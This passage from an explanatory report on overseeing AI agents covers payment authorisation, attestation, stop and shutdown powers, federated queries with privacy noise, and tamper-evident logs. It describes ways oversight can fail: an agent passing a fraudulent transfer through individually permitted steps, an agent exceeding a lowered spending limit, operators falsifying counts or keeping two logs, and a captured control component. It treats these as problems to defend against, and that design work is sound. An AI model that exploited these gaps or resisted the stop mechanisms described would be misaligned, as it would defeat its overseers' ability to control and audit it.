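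A central office for the nine operators would belong to the federated tier. It could reasonably set minimum rules and let each operator add stricter ones. For instance, it might require human approval for every transfer above €50,000, and the processor might lower that threshold to €20,000. The office would be a poor choice to set the maximum dose of a drug or decide which crew may work on live power lines.

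### Permitting a payment by one decision

Suppose the hospital owes its drug supplier €40,000, and the processor's agent proposes to release the payment it has been holding. In many companies, the firewall, the identity system, the device check and the data filter would each apply their own rules. Tallam objects that each has information on only part of what the agent is doing.

Suppose the agent changes the supplier's account number and then releases the payment. Suppliers do change banks, so the rules may permit both steps, and each may pass every control. Together, the steps can send €40,000 to a thief. Controls that check each request without a record of earlier ones cannot detect this.

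In Tallam's alternative, the single component described earlier decides once, with the full context, and the four controls only enforce its decision. These five parts are the architecture's "planes", and they would handle this payment as follows.

1. The agent proposes to read the case file, check the account and release the money. The deciding component examines the whole plan, the agent's earlier actions in the session and the chain of people and agents that delegated the task.
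2. It limits the agent to permissions that everyone in the chain has. If a compliance officer may release €100,000 but gave a planning agent a limit of €50,000, the payment agent cannot release more than €50,000.
3. It restricts what the agent can read to this case, then checks the tool, the amount and the account number.
4. Nobody can simply undo an executed payment, so it refers the release to a human.
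5. If the human approves, the network control lets the request reach the payment system, the identity control issues a short-lived credential, the device control checks the machine, and the data control exposes only the records needed.
6. The deciding component checks the payment system's response and seals a record of the decision and its enforcement.

A rule could block the release at the first step if the agent had changed the account number earlier in the session. Besides allowing or refusing an action, the component can pause it, narrow the agent's permissions, rewrite a request, wait for a condition or undo earlier steps.

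Tallam tested the core of the deciding component on 5,000 random delegation chains, and it calculated the right permissions every time. Because the agents and controls were simulated, the test shows only that the component follows its own rules. Whether it would stop a thief at a real processor remains untested. Few existing agent systems let an outside component inspect a plan before the agent acts, so this check, the most valuable one, may be unavailable. Tallam also acknowledges that an attacker who took over the deciding component would control every decision.

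Tallam puts the component beside the agent to avoid delay, so "deciding once" does not require one distant office. The architecture has seven points at which the component can intervene in an action. If each required a 100-millisecond round trip to another continent, the action would take 0.7 seconds longer. In Tallam's test, a decision on the same machine took about 5 to 15 millionths of a second, so seven would take around a ten-thousandth of a second. The nine operators could each run their own component and take some of their rules from a central office.

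### Permitting a payment by independent confirmation

Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, starts from how institutions control powerful people. When a doctor prescribes a controlled drug, separate authorities vouch for facts such as the patient's record and the doctor's registration, and nobody inspects the doctor's reasoning each time. He applies this arrangement, which he calls institutional attestation, to agents that prescribe drugs or release software. The processor could use it for the €40,000 payment.

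1. The agent declares to a hub that it wants to make the payment. The hub returns a random identifier and a list of the confirmations it needs.
2. The agent collects a signed attestation from each independent source. The hospital confirms that the drugs arrived, the supplier's bank confirms that the account belongs to the supplier, and a screening service confirms that the supplier is not under sanctions. Each attestation includes the identifier and an expiry time.
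3. The hub checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, then applies a fixed rule. It refuses the payment if any attestation is missing.
4. If the payment passes, the hub makes it or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so, and records the decision and the evidence.

The agent carries the evidence but cannot forge it, and has no standing authority to make the payment. A changed account number would fail at the second step no matter who changed it or when, as long as the bank answered honestly. The five-plane architecture would catch the change only if its rules covered that sequence. The architecture checks whether the agent has authority to pay, so it could also approve a false invoice for drugs that never arrived.

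Attestation has a different weakness. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that an agent could still reach a harmful goal through a series of legitimate steps, each with the right evidence. The processor could reduce both weaknesses by combining the designs, so that the deciding component looks at the whole plan and requires attestations for the most important facts.

Each of the three attestations covers a different fact. The hospital knows nothing about the supplier's account, so one dishonest employee at the bank could be enough to get a false account number through. Adding another source covers another fact but does not make the existing checks more reliable.

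Any source can also go offline. If each of three sources is available 99% of the time and their outages are independent, all three are available at the same time about 97% of the time. With ten sources, the figure falls to about 90%. Requiring evidence from more sources to meet the "never" half of the dilemma therefore makes the "always" half harder to meet.

### When the link fails

If the processor loses its connection to a distant overseer, the five-plane architecture can keep working, because the component that makes decisions sits beside the agent. That component would presumably apply the last rules it received and miss any newer ones. If it cannot reach a control whose confirmation it needs, such as the identity system, the payment does not go ahead. Tallam's design lets less sensitive actions proceed before every control has confirmed and undoes them if a control later fails, but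 this would not work for a payment that nobody can reverse.

With institutional attestation, an agent that cannot reach the hub gets no identifier and no permission. If it can reach the hub but not the supplier's bank, it lacks an attestation and the hub refuses the payment. If the connection returns after some attestations have expired, the agent has to collect those again.

Refusing a suspicious transfer is sensible because the transfer can usually wait an hour. Refusing a prescription is harder to defend, since an outage at the register of licences could keep a patient from getting a painkiller. A hospital would need a way to prescribe without the attestation in an emergency, and would have to make sure that nobody used it at other times.

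A central order to stop cannot cross a broken link either. On the disconnected classified network described earlier, the developer had no way to shut its model down. One remedy is to give the agent a permission that expires unless the centre renews it. Suppose the permission lasts 15 minutes and the link fails just after a renewal. The faulty payment agent from earlier could release three more fraudulent transfers before it had to stop. With a four-hour permission, it could release 48. But the shorter permission would also halt a healthy agent during any outage longer than 15 minutes. The processor might well choose 15 minutes and the hospital four hours.

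### Stopping an agent in mid-task

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in October 2026 that companies should treat an advanced model like a powerful insider who might make mistakes or be working for someone else (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*). He wants an authorised person to be able to stop a model at any time, even in the middle of a task.

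Microsoft had published a draft code of conduct for its own models the month before. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the models would have to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than get around the rules. Microsoft had not yet trained models on the draft and planned to use a revised version from 2027. The code therefore states what Microsoft wants, but it is not evidence that its models can be relied on to stop.

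Nadella's principle leaves open who should be authorised. Reid and colleagues point out that failures can spread through a system of agents faster than a human can intervene, which is a reason for automatic limits close to the agent. They also warn that one flaw can recur in every copy of an agent, which is a reason to give somebody the power to stop all the copies. Both powers can exist together, because an operator and a central office can each stop an agent without the other's agreement.

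The effect of mistaken stops depends, though, on how widely each party can stop the agent. Suppose each of the nine operators and a central office makes one mistaken stop a year. If any of them can stop the agent everywhere, all three hospitals lose it at the same time, ten times a year. If operators can stop only their own agents, each hospital loses it twice a year, once through its own mistake and once through the central office's.

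Stopping an agent mid-task can also leave work half done. The processor's agent may have told the supplier that the money is on its way but not yet sent it. Tallam's architecture saves the state of the work before an action takes effect and, where possible, pairs actions with steps that reverse them. Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be reversed, so operators need to decide beforehand what staff should do after a stop. They also need a way to stop the agent without the model's cooperation, such as cancelling the credentials it uses to make payments.

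### Separating evidence from judgement

Judging an agent's record afterwards is rarely urgent, so a central body is well suited to do it. However, in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) argue against one central authority, because whoever controlled all the evidence could also control the conclusions. They propose three roles: producers, such as engineers, generate logs and test results; verifiers, such as internal auditors, check them independently; and adjudicators, such as a board, decide how much confidence a decision requires and resolve conflicts.

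The adjudicators set a threshold τ(*D*) in advance for each decision *D*, such as keeping the agent in use. They approve the decision only if confidence in it, given the evidence *E*, exceeds that threshold: Conf(*D* | *E*) > τ(*D*). The threshold is higher where a mistake could kill someone. Conf measures how well the evidence supports the decision, not the probability that the agent will work.

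In one example, two hospitals use the same diagnostic model and both report 94% accuracy. One introduced the model through a randomised trial, notes when doctors overrule it and keeps records that outsiders can check. The other let doctors use it as they liked and has only the accuracy figure. The first hospital may have enough evidence to justify keeping the model, but the second does not. A central judge who approved the model once for every hospital would miss this difference.

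Approval also has to expire, since evidence becomes outdated as models and their users change. Srivastava and Sah illustrate this with an exponential decline in confidence, which they do not claim to have derived from data. If confidence starts at 0.95 and declines at 2% a week, it falls below a threshold of 0.80 during the ninth week. The adjudicators would need fresh evidence by then, even if nothing had visibly gone wrong.

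Nobody has yet tested whether the proposal leads to better decisions, and it does not deal with operators who manipulate their evidence. Most of the verifiers are colleagues of the producers, so on the scale described earlier they would score low on who controls the auditor. Outside assessors embedded at a developer would score higher, but they cannot stop the agent at a hospital.

The German hospital's staff could produce the evidence, visiting inspectors could verify it, and the medical-device authority could decide whether the agent stays in use. A central office could write the standard of evidence for all nine operators without taking any of those roles.

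## Asking questions of records that stay where they are

A central office that sets the standard of evidence still has to get evidence from nine operators. A federated query, in which each operator returns an answer but keeps its records, would let the office do so without collecting the logs. Medical regulators have worked this way for more than a decade. Their experience is probably the best test so far of premise 6 of the argument for a central store, that no distributed design does as well.

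### How a federated query works

Suppose the overseer wants to know how often the agent orders more than 15 mg of a drug per kilogram of body weight. A hospital that exports its logs might first blur its patients' weights, as in the earlier example, but a federated query can use the exact weights because they never have to leave the hospital.

1. The three hospitals agree on a common format, such as doses in milligrams and weights in kilograms, and each converts a copy of its records.
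2. The overseer writes a short program that counts last week's orders above the limit, and sends it to each hospital.
3. Staff at each hospital read the program and run it on their own records.
4. They check the result before releasing it. They might withhold any count below five, since it could point to a particular patient.
5. The overseer combines the answers.

If the hospitals report 8 of 4,000 orders, 6 of 3,000 and 42 of 3,500, the combined figure is 56 of 10,500. The separate figures are more useful because they show that the third hospital's rate is six times that of each of the other two, so the overseer knows where to send an examiner.

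Mistakes made in the first step are the hardest to notice. One hospital may distinguish wrong doses that a pharmacist caught from those that reached a patient, while the common format has a single code for both. İlgen, Tolias and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics*, call such errors silent because a wrong code in the right format passes every check, whereas a missing file stops the program and somebody fixes it. They are particularly wary of using language models to convert records, though many institutions have no other practical way to do so at scale. They expect such models to make more mistakes with rare tumours and minority languages, and want them to leave a term unconverted rather than guess. A central store would contain the same errors if operators converted their records before sending them.

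Federated query is easily confused with federated learning, the method from Project Aurora. Federated learning improves a shared model by combining each site's changes to the model's parameters, while federated query answers a question. Federated learning also makes it harder to check what information leaves each site. A hospital's privacy officer can read a query result such as "42 of 3,500" and decide whether to release it, but nobody can read a million parameter changes and tell what they reveal about a patient. Researchers have sometimes reconstructed training data from such changes.

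### Weekly counts with privacy noise

Nine weekly totals are enough to detect the faulty update from the earlier calculation at three standard deviations, the same as with pooled logs, because the calculation uses only the totals.

Even a large total can expose somebody, though. Suppose a hospital reveals how many patients set off an alarm last week, and then how many patients under 95 did. If it has only one patient aged 95 or over, anyone can subtract the second number from the first and learn whether that patient set off an alarm. Withholding small counts doesn't help, because both numbers are large.

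The standard defence is differential privacy, which adds random noise to each answer. With a privacy parameter ε (epsilon), one person's records can change the probability of any answer by at most a factor of *e*^ε. This factor is about 2.7 when ε is 1 and about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, so a smaller ε gives stronger privacy. For a count, the noise usually comes from a Laplace distribution with scale *s*/ε, where the sensitivity *s* is the most that one person can change the count. If each patient or customer can set off at most one alarm a week, *s* is 1 for a weekly count of alarms.

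Each operator's count already has a variance of 100, and Laplace noise adds 2(*s*/ε)². At ε = 1 the noise adds 2, so the nine-operator total has a variance of 9 × 102 = 918 and a standard deviation of 30.3. The excess of 90 alarms is still almost three standard deviations. At ε = 0.1 the noise adds 200, the variance of the total is 9 × 300 = 2,700, and the excess falls to 1.7 standard deviations.

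| Noise | Standard deviation of the total | Excess, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 3.0 |
| ε = 1, at each operator | 30.3 | 3.0 |
| ε = 0.1, at each operator | 52 | 1.7 |
| ε = 0.1, once, on the total | 33 | 2.7 |

Moderate privacy therefore makes the fault almost no harder to see here. With strong privacy, the overseer would need three weeks of counts to see it as clearly as with one week of exact counts.

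The last row of the table assumes secure aggregation. Each pair of operators agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its count and the other subtracts from its own. The random numbers cancel when the overseer adds up the nine counts, so the overseer gets the right total but cannot read any single count. Together, the operators then need to add only as much noise as one operator would otherwise add alone. However, the overseer can no longer see which site a problem comes from.

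The calculation is also somewhat optimistic. If one patient can set off five alarms a week, the noise has to be five times as large, and the excess falls to about 2.5 standard deviations even at ε = 1. Privacy loss also accumulates with each answer. If a patient's records could affect every weekly count for a year, 52 answers at ε = 0.1 add up to a total ε of 5.2, which is weak protection.

This noise would also do little to hide the rise in the defence ministry's weekly alarms from 100 to 300 before an operation. It hides one person's contribution, and its standard deviation is only 14 even at ε = 0.1, so a jump of 200 would still be obvious.

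### One borrower at three banks

Some harms don't show up in counts. Suppose a metals trader borrows €4 million from each of the three banks and pledges the same 500 tonnes of copper, worth €5 million, for every loan. The agent at each bank sees a loan with ample security. Each bank's weekly count of secured loans rises by one, which nobody would notice even without noise. To catch the trader, somebody has to see that the same warehouse receipt appears in three loan files.

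Private record matching, which cryptographers call private set intersection, lets two banks find the receipts they have in common without revealing the others. Both banks scramble their receipt numbers with the same public function, but each also uses a secret number of its own. Without the secret numbers, either bank could scramble every possible receipt number and compare the results with the other's scrambled list to work out which receipts it holds.

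Suppose, as a small example, that the public function turns the copper receipt into the number 7, and the banks keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. Bank A's secret is 3, so it calculates 7³ = 343, which leaves a remainder of 21, and sends 21 to Bank B. Bank B's secret is 5, so it raises 21 to the fifth power and gets a remainder of 14. Bank B also sends Bank A the remainder of 7⁵, which is 17, and Bank A cubes 17 and gets a remainder of 14 too. The order in which the secrets are applied makes no difference, so the same receipt always produces the same final number at both banks. Real systems use numbers so large that neither bank can work backwards to the other's unmatched receipts.

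The method needs an identifier that is exactly the same at both banks. If the trader obtained three different receipts for the same copper, the banks would find no match. Somebody also has to guess which field to compare before knowing what the fraud looks like. A dishonest bank could add invented entries to its list, such as companies it wants as customers, to find out which of them bank elsewhere. A match is only the start of an investigation, and the banks then need legal permission to discuss a client. A match between the ministry and the grid operator might itself be secret.

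Longer chains are even harder to trace, because when money passes through several banks under different names, investigators have to find each link before they know where to look for the next. Project Aurora's decentralised arrangement could miss such links even when it identified the launderers, so a central store has an advantage for detecting this kind of harm.

Swift, the cooperative whose network carries payment messages between banks, has tried both matching and learning with 13 financial institutions (Swift, 2025). In one trial, participants used privacy-enhancing technology to check intelligence about suspicious accounts with one another in real time. This is close to private matching, but Swift reported no detection figures for it. In the other trial, participants used federated learning to train a model on ten million artificial transactions. It was twice as effective at identifying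 known frauds as a model trained on a single institution's data.

PYMNTS's *Google Cloud and Swift Partner on AI Model Training* describes the planned design, in which a server coordinates the work, software at each bank does the training, and secure aggregation combines the results. GTR's *Swift signs up major banks to AI fraud prevention pilots* reports that Swift also wanted to test whether anyone could reconstruct the banks' data from the trained model.

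Swift's announcement did not give the underlying rates, so "twice as effective" could mean a rise from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%. It also compared the result with one bank working alone, not with a pool of every bank's data. The result is therefore decent evidence that cooperation helps, but it doesn't show what the banks lost by keeping their data apart. Swift planned a second phase with real transactions.

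### Sentinel: federated queries about medicines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses federated queries to study medicines already on sale. Congress required a monitoring system in 2007, and the FDA launched that system, Sentinel, in full in February 2016 after a pilot. Insurers and health-care organisations keep their own billing and medical records and convert them to a common format. According to the FDA, an operations centre sends them a program, and they run it and return de-identified results.

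Sentinel Initiative's *What's Happening with Sentinel* reports that the network includes about 138.7 million people whose records are still growing, and that 123 drug studies since 2016 have contributed to FDA actions or discussion.

One of these drugs was clozapine, which treats schizophrenia but can dangerously reduce white blood cells. The FDA had required doctors to document regular blood tests. Sentinel's data showed how patients used the drug and how closely doctors followed the testing rules, and reviewers also read the charts of some patients whose cell counts had fallen. In November 2024, an advisory committee that saw this and other evidence voted 14 to 1 that the documentation was not necessary for safe use. The FDA dropped the requirement the next year.

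Sentinel also searches for harms nobody has suspected. In one pilot, the search linked the migraine drug erenumab to a group of disorders of the brain's blood vessels. Analysts then examined individual patients' histories and found little reason to think the drug was the cause. An overseer of AI agents would need a similar way to examine individual cases, because a count can reveal an unusual pattern but rarely explains it.

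These searches have produced less than Sentinel's answers to specific questions. According to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025), they mostly reproduced what clinical trials had already found. Two produced alerts that the FDA investigated further, and it closed both at an early stage. The drugs may simply have had no large undiscovered harms. But an AI overseer would particularly want to find unknown faults, and Sentinel is not yet strong evidence that federated queries are good at finding them.

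The FDA also records when Sentinel's core system cannot answer a question, which happened with 134 safety concerns in those three years. Apart from concerns about pregnancy, the commonest reason was a lack of clinical data such as laboratory results, which affected 60 concerns. For 43, the codes in the records could not identify the medical condition well enough. Too few patients was a reason for only three. (A concern could have more than one reason.)

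Most of these failures don't count against federated queries, because a central store of the same insurance claims would have lacked the same laboratory results. The exceptions, at least in part, are 21 concerns that needed a link to records the network could not reach and another 25 for which the records did not follow patients for long enough. Short follow-up is a particular problem with cancer, which can take years to appear. The Operations Center thinks linking records from different sources could help, but the sources would first have to adopt the same privacy-preserving method. The Sentinel Initiative acknowledges that a patient who changes health plan may currently have more than one identifier, so the same patient can look like two people.

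The FDA added sources that link insurance claims to health records to supply missing clinical detail. *The FDA Sentinel Real World Evidence Data Enterprise (RWE-DE)* describes networks that together cover about 25 million people. The FDA can use them to answer more detailed questions, but about far fewer patients.

### DARWIN EU and the wait for an answer

The European Medicines Agency has a similar network, DARWIN EU, which has delivered about 110 studies since 2022, according to the agency's *Data Analysis and Real World Interrogation Network (DARWIN EU)* page. In February 2026, the network had 40 data partners in 18 European countries, with records on more than 250 million patients, according to the agency's *Real-world evidence framework to support EU regulatory decision-making*.

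DARWIN EU also studied clozapine, and found across five databases and more than 40,000 patients that the dangerous fall in white blood cells was very rare and mostly happened in the first two months of treatment. The agency's safety committee used this and other evidence to recommend less frequent blood tests. Two networks on different continents had helped regulators reach similar conclusions without either network collecting its patients' records in one place.

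Speed is the main weakness. The median study took 4.8 months from approval of its plan to results, and regulators sometimes need an answer within weeks. Much of the delay arises because scientific boards at the data partners have to approve a study before anyone can analyse the data. If the nine operators took as long to return results on the faulty update, the update would set off nearly 1,900 extra alarms before the overseer had an answer. The operators could avoid most of the wait by approving a weekly count in advance. Eight of DARWIN EU's partners have given blanket approvals of this kind, which the agency says significantly shorten studies. Questions about an unfamiliar fault would probably still be slow to answer.

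The number of partners can also overstate how many take part in a typical study. The median study used six of the 40, though that was double the figure for the year before. When the agency surveyed 40 people who had requested studies, 27 replied, and about 30% of those said the results had supported a formal regulatory decision. Many complained that results varied too much between sites to compare. The agency can reduce the variation caused by inconsistent coding, but some of it reflects real differences between patients and health systems, which a central store would not remove.

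### ASIAS: a neutral keeper for airline records

American aviation went further towards a central store. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the industry launched Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) in October 2007 to find dangerous trends before they caused accidents. The FAA (2021) told Congress that ASIAS began with only a few airlines and manufacturers, along with government and labour representatives.

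ASIAS combines the FAA's own data with airlines' private safety records and information from manufacturers. The non-profit research organisation MITRE looks after the airlines' records in de-identified form to encourage airlines to take part. *Avionics and Aviation Communications Systems*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, lists ASIAS among programmes that centralise the storage of flight data.

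ASIAS is therefore evidence that competitors will sometimes let an outside organization hold their records. But they gave them to MITRE, not to the regulator that can ground their planes. The nine operators might likewise be more willing to give their records to a neutral third party than to the developer or a government.

That arrangement has drawbacks for oversight. A 2021 audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's safety inspectors had no access to ASIAS's national trends, which could have improved their work, HSToday reported. The FAA also lacked a robust way to prioritize requests for analysis, and did not expect ASIAS to have full predictive capabilities until 2025, 18 years after its launch.

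Records still need to be made comparable when they are moved to one place. MITRE (2021) said that data scientists spend 80% of their time on data quality, and argued that common standards would help both central and distributed analysis.

### Faults that an average hides

A combined answer can look normal even when errors rise sharply in a small group. Suppose the three hospitals' agents handle 10,000 medication orders a week and make mistakes in 2% of them, or about 200. Fifty of the orders are for newborns. An update then raises the error rate for newborns from 2% to 30%, which adds 14 mistakes a week. The overall rate rises only to 2.14%, well within normal variation. A separate count for newborns would show 15 mistakes a week instead of the usual one.

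Oh and Bui (2026), in *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models*, argue that federated learning is prone to such failures. They consider general-purpose AI models that many sites adapt to their own data. If one site's adaptation weakens the model's safety behaviour or serves a minority badly, the average may barely change. Secure aggregation makes this worse by hiding the individual updates that might have revealed the problem.

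Oh and Bui also reviewed 12 sets of tests for AI systems. The six for federated systems revealed little about how models behave, and the six that examined behaviour assumed direct access to the model. The ratings were partly subjective, and the paper contains no experiment. It makes a good case that such failures could go unnoticed, but does not show how often they do.

İlgen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about hospital data, arguing that keeping records apart leaves bias and bad data in place but "removes the view of them". They want each site to report how its data are distributed and how well a model performs there, alongside any combined figure. They also think testing an existing model at every site is often more valuable than training a new one across all of them, because testing takes fewer resources and shows directly where the model fails. They expect large, well-funded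 urban cancer centres to dominate such networks, so the patients of a small rural hospital that cannot take part may be missing altogether.

The noise added to protect privacy can hide faults when counts are reported by site and by group. If each of the three hospitals adds noise at ε = 1 to its count of mistakes with newborns, the 14 extra mistakes still stand out at about five standard deviations. At ε = 0.1, which protects the babies' records more strongly, they amount to only about 0.6 standard deviations, so the noise would hide the fault that was harming the babies. To detect faults that affect small groups, an overseer would have to accept weaker privacy for those counts or let an examiner read the records at the hospital.

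### When a site sends a false answer

An operator might report no alarms because nothing went wrong or because its logging software had stopped working. Ge and Koshizuka (2026), in *Extending FAIR Principles with Observability for Trustworthy Federated Learning*, propose that each site keep its logs but send a signed summary of whether its systems were healthy and its data fresh and complete. They have built a prototype with two participants, in which one participant can see that the other's data source lacks a working monitor. The scores in these summaries do not yet affect how the system combines the sites' results. A signature shows only who sent a summary, so a site could sign a false one.

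*Governance-Aware Federated Learning for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Janardhan, S and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when sites submit false reports. In its simulation, ten organisations jointly trained a model to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In each round, every organisation sent in its updated model, with scores for how equally the model treated men and women and how stable its explanations were. Two of the ten inflated their scores by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

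Over 25 rounds and five repetitions, the two sent 250 false reports. A verifier that recalculated the scores with its own test data caught all of them, but the system caught none when it relied on the organisations' own figures. The second result was almost inevitable, since a system that accepts every report can't detect a false one. The lies were also large. The verifier allowed differences of up to 0.024, so it would have missed an organisation that inflated its scores by 0.02.

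Checking took 174 milliseconds a round instead of about 4, a 45-fold increase that would hardly matter in practice. False accusations would be a bigger problem. When ten honest organisations had unusual mixes of data, the verifier excluded them in 15 of 50 cases in the final round, and in 11 of those cases it did so because their reports did not match its own results. A children's hospital could easily look dishonest under such a test only because its patients are different.

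The experiment applies less directly to federated queries. The verifier had its own test data and the model each organisation had sent, so it could recalculate the scores. If a hospital answers a query by reporting 100 alarms when it had 130, the overseer cannot recalculate the count, because the only evidence is in the hospital's log.

An examiner could visit and run the same program again. If a hospital had falsified five of the past 52 weekly counts, an examiner who checked ten weeks at random would have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one. The check works only if the hospital has not also altered the log to match.

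## Locally held records that outsiders can check

A hospital that reports false weekly counts can fool a visiting examiner by rewriting its log to match. By publishing a short fingerprint of the log every day, the hospital could rule out most such rewriting without handing over the log.

### Hashes, signatures and trees

A hash function is a public formula that turns any file into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. A common one, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing "2.5 mg" to "25 mg" in the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. Nor does anybody know a practical way to recover a file from its hash, except by guessing files and hashing each guess.

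A digital signature shows who vouched for a file. The signer keeps a private key secret and gives out a matching public key. Software combines the private key with the file's hash to make the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. If someone changes the file afterwards, the signature no longer matches.

A hash tree lets the hospital publish a single hash for all its records, so an outsider doesn't have to store millions of hashes. Suppose the hospital's agent makes eight records in a day.

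1. The hospital hashes each record, which gives h1 to h8.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives h12, h34, h56 and h78.
3. It repeats this with the four results, which gives h1234 and h5678.
4. It hashes those two together and publishes the result, called the root.

An auditor later wants to check record 3. The hospital sends the record and three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The auditor hashes the record to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines that with h12 to get h1234, and combines that with h5678 to get the root. If the result matches the published root, the auditor knows that record 3 was in the log when the hospital published the root, without having seen the other seven records.

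Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to this proof. Twenty levels of pairing cover 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 records, so an auditor can check any one of about a million records with about twenty hashes, or 640 bytes.

### Why somebody has to compare roots

If the hospital changes record 3 a month later, the record's hash changes, and so do h34, h1234 and the root. The hospital cannot make the altered record match the root it has already published, so anyone who kept that root can detect the change.

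The hospital can also prove that it has only added to the log. After the first four records, the root was h1234. To show that the eight-record log extends the earlier one, the hospital sends h5678, and the auditor combines it with the old root to get the new root. The result would not match if the hospital had deleted or changed any of the first four records.

A dishonest hospital could get round both checks by keeping two logs from the start, giving the regulator the root of a clean log and the patient's family the root of the real one. Every proof would look valid to both, and they would discover the deception only by comparing roots. Such logs therefore need independent witnesses who collect the roots, check that each extends the last, and compare what they have received.

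Reilly (2026), in *Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records*, proposes that an operator submit its root at least daily to an outside timestamping service. The operator would also deposit the root in an archive that someone else runs, and preferably use two independent services for each job. The proposal is an internet draft with no official standing. Anyone can submit such a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet.

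In *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator*, Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues (2026) describe software for supervised AI testing in Luxembourg. They report that its tamper-evident log works for two components so far. They give the log only a partial rating, partly because its value also depends on accurate clocks and on who holds the log's published root. A live pilot with a regulator tested how the software combines and reports results, but not the log.

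### False, missing and guessable entries

A published root commits the hospital to what it wrote, even if that was false. If the logging software records 2.5 mg when the agent ordered 25 mg, the tree will preserve the mistake. Reilly thinks his design is most likely to fail because people will take a verified register as proof that an AI system is well governed. He wants any software that displays verification results to avoid words such as "compliant", "approved" and "safe". Even a true entry may leave the overseer's question unanswered, as the three entries about the patient's death did.

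Missing entries are harder to deal with. Reilly's register lists an organisation's AI systems and the main events in their use, such as evaluations and suspensions, but not individual requests. He proposes that the operator regularly sign a statement of what the register covers, how the operator looks for unregistered systems and which gaps it knows about. The statement would not reveal omissions, but any omission would breach a signed claim. Auditors could then compare the register with independent evidence, such as payments to AI suppliers and network traffic. Neither would show the grid engineer's use of a free chatbot on her own phone.

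Comparison also works for individual orders. If the hospital's log has 990 orders for the week and the pharmacy's has 1,000, the hospital's log is missing at least ten. This check relies on the two logs being independent, and would probably fail if the same faulty software wrote both.

Hashing alone does not hide a short field. Suppose the hospital tries to conceal whether a patient is pregnant by publishing only the hash of the answer. Anyone can hash "yes" and "no" and see which one matches. A date of birth is little better, because a laptop can try all of the roughly 40,000 plausible dates almost instantly. To prevent this, the hospital adds a salt, a long random number that it keeps secret, to the field before hashing. Reilly requires at least 128 random bits, so a guesser would face about 3 × 10³⁸ possible salts for each date. Every field has its own salt, so the hospital can reveal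 one field to an auditor without exposing the rest.

Salts may also help the hospital comply with privacy law. If it has to erase a field, it can destroy the value and the salt but keep the hash, and outsiders can still verify the tree. Reilly warns that a field with few possible values remains guessable after erasure, but by his own account of salts, only someone who kept a copy of the salt could guess it. He acknowledges that the law has not settled whether a field counts as erased if its hash remains, and recommends keeping personal data out of the register where possible.

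Someone who steals the operator's signing key can forge new records, but cannot add them to a period whose root is already public. If roots are published daily, the thief can backdate a record by at most a day. Reilly also proposes that operators log every key change, so that auditors know which key was valid at any given time.

Even a register with every field hidden reveals when entries arrive. A competitor, or an enemy of the defence ministry, would know from a burst of suspensions that something had gone wrong. An operator can hide the timing by publishing entries in batches on a fixed schedule, but the overseer then also learns of the incident later.

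### The broken attribution chain

In the earlier example of the held payment, the hospital and the processor had accurate logs, but an investigator could not reliably join them. Reid and colleagues call this a broken attribution chain. They propose that every organisation keep its own segment of the log and sign the record of what its agents did. A shared identity system would link each agent to an organisation accountable for it, and a tamper-evident structure would expose later changes. They caution that a signature commits the organisation to its account of an action but does not prove that the action happened.

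In another internet draft, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) explain how the segments could fit together. Every participant copies the same trace identifier into its records, along with a reference to the previous event. An agent's authority can change in the middle of a task, so each change gets a record too.

Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical purchase that shows why those changes matter. A company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers. While the agent is negotiating with a seller's agent, the company realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. With invented times and a price of $14,000, the two segments might look like this.

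| Time | Buyer's segment | Seller's segment |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | Manager sets a limit of $20,000 | – |
| Monday 09:05 | Agent checks its limit and opens talks | Agent receives proof of authority up to $20,000 |
| Wednesday 11:00 | Manager lowers the limit to $10,000 | – |
| Thursday 15:00 | Agent accepts $14,000 | Agent receives acceptance at $14,000 |

An investigator can find both segments by their trace identifier, check the signatures and put the events in order. The lower limit had been in force for 28 hours when the buyer's agent accepted. The buyer's segment alone could not have shown what the seller knew, but the seller's segment contains no record that anyone told the seller about the lower limit. The fault therefore appears to lie in the buyer's system.

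Suppose instead that the buyer never lowered the limit but regrets the deal. On Friday it adds a false entry dated Wednesday. If the buyer published Wednesday's root on Wednesday night, the altered log won't match that root.

A disagreement about the price is harder to settle. If the seller's segment records $16,000, both segments still have valid signatures, so the investigator knows that one is false but not which. Reid and colleagues recommend that both agents confirm the terms in a structured message before they commit. If each agent also signed that message and kept the other's signed copy, neither company could later change the price without contradicting the copy it had signed.

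Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose registering important records with several log services and checking that they agree, in case one service is dishonest. They acknowledge that their architecture does not protect against a service that refuses to record what happened, or against collusion among all the parties. Later participants can also learn from the trace roughly how large a task is and who worked on it earlier. An organisation can limit this by replacing the earlier names with a code that only it can decode, but investigators then need its cooperation to recover the names.

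The shared identity system is probably the least mature part. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, found no deployed standard that can verify a chain of delegation from one agent to a second and then to a third. OAuth, a widely used system for granting software access to an account, handles a single delegation well. The paper also cites figures showing that only 22% of organisations give agents their own identities, while 46% run them on shared keys. A signature from a shared key might identify the company but not the agent.

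### Hardware that vouches for the code

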